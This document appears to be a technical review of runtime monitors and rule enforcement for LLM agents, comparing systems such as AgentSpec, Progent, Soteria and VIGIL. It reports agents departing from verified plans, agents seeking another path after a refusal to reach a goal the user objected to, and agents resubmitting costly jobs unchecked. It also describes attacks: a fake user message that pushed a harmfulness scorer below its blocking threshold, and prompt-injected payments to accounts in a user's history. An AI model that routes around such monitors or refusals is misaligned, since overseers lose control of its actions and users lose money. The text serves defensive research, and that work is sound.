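Yu and colleagues tested a rule that lets a banking agent pay only accounts the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. In 288 attacks, no money reached the attacker's account. But in eight of them, the agent made the payment the attacker had asked for to someone else in the history. The rule permits this, and the benchmark doesn't count it as a successful attack, but the user still loses the money.

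A set of rules can also have a gap even when each rule is reasonable. Li and colleagues studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents. In a set of skills published by NVIDIA, no rule limited how often an agent could resubmit a failed computing job. The agent kept submitting jobs to expensive processors, and NVIDIA acknowledged the cost as a real concern.

Careful reading of the policy helps but doesn't catch every incorrect or missing rule. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared its formal rules with the written policies clause by clause, but still had to correct some rules and add others after a later audit of its results.

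If the rules have a gap, the log shows only permitted actions. The developer learns of the failure from an unexpected bill, a complaint or a missing file, and has to trace it back to the actions that caused it.

### The learned model still fits

The monitor in *ProbGuard* doesn't update its Markov chain during use, so a new language model, prompt or tool can make its probabilities wrong. AgentGuard updates its counts during use, but old records can outweigh new ones for a long time after a change. ShieldAgent's weights and the error rates used by Solko-Breslin and colleagues can go out of date in the same way.

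With Cedar, FORGE or Agent-C, the same call with the same history and facts gets the same verdict whichever model proposed it. But another model may attempt different actions, including more that the rules don't cover. When He and colleagues tested AgentSpec with four models, the share of airline-task runs without a violation ranged from 62% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 86% with Claude Opus 4.6. On tasks with files, documents and a command line, Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of the four, 46.5%, and GPT-5.4 mini the highest, 93%. A good result with one model and one set of tools is therefore weak evidence that another combination will do well.

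Attackers can also change the conditions. Zabolotnii cites a deployment in which a language model scored each tool call from 0 to 10 for harmfulness, and the system paused any call that scored 3 or more. When researchers added a fake user message, the average score of one harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 trials, the score fell below the threshold of 3.

A developer can test whether a learned model still fits by comparing its predictions with new runs. If ProbGuard estimates an 86% chance of staying safe in some state, about 14 of 100 simulated runs from that state should become unsafe. If 30 do, the model is out of date. Live runs are less useful for this test because the monitor intervenes in the cases where the prediction matters most, which changes the outcome.

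Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. It assigned 105 to evaluating behaviour and only 14 to whether validation remains valid over time.

### The intervention works

An agent can ignore a warning but not a refusal, so warnings put no upper limit on harm. They can still be worth using, because in ProbGuard's household experiments they had a better trade-off between safety and task completion than some of the stopping rules. When the system warned the model at θ = 0.9, 14% of runs were unsafe and 48% of tasks were completed. When it stopped runs at θ = 0.3, 29% of runs were unsafe and 49% of tasks were completed.

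Proving that a plan obeys the rules also doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey them if nothing enforces the plan. In Soteria, a language model writes a plan before the agent uses any tools, and a verifier tries to prove that every way of following the plan obeys the rules. He et al. tested this without a monitor on airline tasks, with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent's model. The agent still broke a rule in 20% of tasks because it could depart from the plan. When they added a monitor that blocked forbidden calls, there were no violations.

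Even a successful block stops only one action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. This is useful if the agent finds a harmless way to finish the task, but if the user objected to the goal itself, the agent may still reach it through a call that the rules allow.

Ineffective interventions leave signs in the log, such as several warnings and then a violation in the same run, or a refused call followed by a different call with the same effect.

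### Small error rates over many actions

Suppose an agent attempts 20 unsafe actions, and the monitor has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%. To reduce this to 5%, the monitor could miss only about one unsafe action in 400.

Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, as in the earlier example of 20 files. Even with independent errors, an attacker who can try again after each refusal has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts.

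False alarms add up as well. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are unsafe, and that the monitor detects 90% of unsafe actions and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It raises

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 990 = 9 + 49.5$$

or about 58 alarms, of which 9 are right. Five in six alarms are false because safe actions are so much more common. Perfect detection would add only one correct alarm. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would help more, leaving about 19 alarms, nearly half of them right.

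A monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends on how common violations are. Li and colleagues report a precision of 89.6% for VIGIL, but nearly half of their test runs contained a violation. VIGIL caught 95.8% of the violations and wrongly flagged 10% of the compliant runs. If one run in a hundred contained a violation and these rates stayed the same, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

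### Frequent approval requests

If a monitor sends every alarm to a person, most requests will concern harmless actions, and the person may start approving them without reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave too little information. For example, running `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

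These reports show that a developer can't assume the user is attentive, though they describe cases that went wrong and so don't measure how often people approve a harmful action. If the user in the example above habitually approves half of the unsafe actions that the monitor flags, a monitor that detects 90% of unsafe actions prevents only 45% of them. AgentSpec's `user_inspection` and Progent's requests to expand permissions both depend on how well the user answers.

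According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show only the command, on a single line. A longer description of the command may not be enough either, because the information needed to judge an action may lie elsewhere (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). For example, to decide whether an agent may send `res.txt` to a vendor, a user needs to know which files the agent copied into it earlier.

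Permanently allowing a type of action reduces the number of requests, but it also permits later actions that nobody has reviewed. Many approvals in a row are weak evidence that the user trusts the agent, because they may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests. In commercial agents, the only alternative to asking the user is often a language model that reviews the actions, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users may have little or no control over that model.

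A developer could instead refuse clearly forbidden calls automatically, allow harmless ones, and require approval only for rare actions that are hard to undo. The rules must be good enough to sort the calls, so the earlier conditions still apply.

### Comparisons by other research teams

Several teams have tested AgentSpec or Progent, but each had a competing system of its own. Li and colleagues used 152 recorded runs, many with violations that became visible only over several steps:

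| Monitor | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, in 80 compliant runs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge | 48 | 5 |
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |

Progent raised false alarms because it refuses by default any command its policies don't list, and those policies rarely listed every safe command. On cases from AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, AgentSpec caught 96.7% and Progent 95.0%.

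Li and colleagues treat both Progent and AgentSpec as limited to the current call. This is true of Progent's conditions, but AgentSpec's predicates can search the trace. Li and colleagues also describe FORGE, under its earlier name PCAS, as having no memory of earlier events, although its rules follow dependencies through the whole run.

He and colleagues found that AgentSpec increased the share of airline tasks completed without a violation for three of their four models, but reduced the share of shop tasks completed without one for all four. Soteria did better than AgentSpec with every model in both settings. With Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for AgentSpec, but cost more than twice as much per task. Soteria had no violations, but this result is less impressive because its monitor enforces the same formal rules that the researchers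 used to count violations.

Yu and colleagues reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using Gemma 4 both as the agent's model and to write the rules. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%. In a later revision, Progent's developers report a reduction from 39.9% to 1.0% across the whole benchmark. Completion of ordinary tasks fell by about 17 percentage points in the rerun, compared with 3 in the developers' results. Because the rerun had only 16 ordinary tasks, the true drop could plausibly be from 4 to 31 points.

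The attacks that still succeeded explain part of the gap. Twelve of the 16 occurred in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. A rule based only on such a request can't restrict the payment to the right account. Yu and colleagues' own rule stopped these attacks, but it also refused the legitimate payment in one of the two tasks.

None of these comparisons includes ProbGuard, AgentGuard, VeriGuard or the method of Solko-Breslin and colleagues. The wider evidence is also limited. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies and calls the relationship between safety and enforcement overhead its most consequential finding, but it bases that finding on one study.

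Existing benchmarks also make it hard to test rules that depend on earlier steps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied such rules to recorded runs from two benchmarks. The recordings mostly lacked approvals and timestamps, so the rules did little more than flag risky actions, and a keyword list would have given the same verdicts.

### Testing and audit

A monitor's rules can also serve as tests before deployment. Li and colleagues ran published skills in an isolated environment and replaced outside commands with substitutes that only logged each call. VIGIL raised alarms in 44 of 216 runs, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. Some came from agents ignoring a stated rule, and others from missing or contradictory instructions. Developers could correct such instructions before agents used the skills in a live system.

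Mirto and colleagues recommend combining runtime monitoring with adversarial tests and records that an auditor can use. Zabolotnii specifies that such a record should include the versions of the rules and components, the result of each check, the reviewer and the reason for the decision. Under Zabolotnii's policy, an approval applies only to the versions that the reviewer saw, so approval of a payment lapses if the agent then changes the account number. If no qualified reviewer is available in time, the action waits or stops. The policy gave the specified result in all 18 hand-written test sequences, while a version that ignored changes after approval did so in 13. Zabolotnii wrote both the policy and the sequences, so the test checks consistency and doesn't provide evidence from real use.

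Using a language model as the auditor is risky. Im had people confirm that the agent made a forbidden change in 11 conversations. The model judge approved 10 or 11 of them, depending on what information it received. A stronger model approved six. With the policy document, it rejected all 11 but also most of the correct conversations. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when Im repeated the test, so consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy.

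A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the database should have changed with whether it did. But the benchmark specified whether a change was expected, and a deployed service usually doesn't have this information. An auditor can still start from the recorded database changes and ask what authorised each one, instead of judging how well the conversation reads.

### Are fixed rules the only dependable layer?

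The case for fixed rules is strongest when someone is trying to deceive the agent. Zabolotnii argues that if a learned model can authorise an action, nothing can stop the action when the model is wrong. The fake message that lowered a harmfulness score shows how this can happen, but it couldn't have changed a comparison of two account numbers. Fixed rules also don't need to anticipate every attack. Yu and colleagues found that seven of the nine attack goals in AgentDojo's bank depended on whether the user had named the account or other target of the change. A rule that checks this works however the attacker words the request.

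The opposing view is that people can write rules only for harms they have thought of. Zabolotnii's checks missed about a quarter of the relevant changes once someone else wrote the test cases. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a language model that read the whole run caught more violations than AgentSpec or Progent, with fewer false alarms. It had no separate rule for each way of breaking the policy, but could sometimes recognise a violation from context.

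The default refusal in Progent and Cedar answers part of this objection, but it doesn't prevent harm done through permitted calls, such as a payment to the wrong person in the transaction history. The more narrowly the developer can describe the agent's work, the less harm remains possible. A banking agent with a few tools can do far fewer unexpected things than an agent that can run any shell command.

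The two kinds of check can work together if the learned one can only add restrictions. A classifier could then block calls that the fixed rules allow, but an attacker who fooled it could still make only the calls that those rules permit. This arrangement causes more false alarms, so it makes most sense for actions that are rare and hard to reverse.
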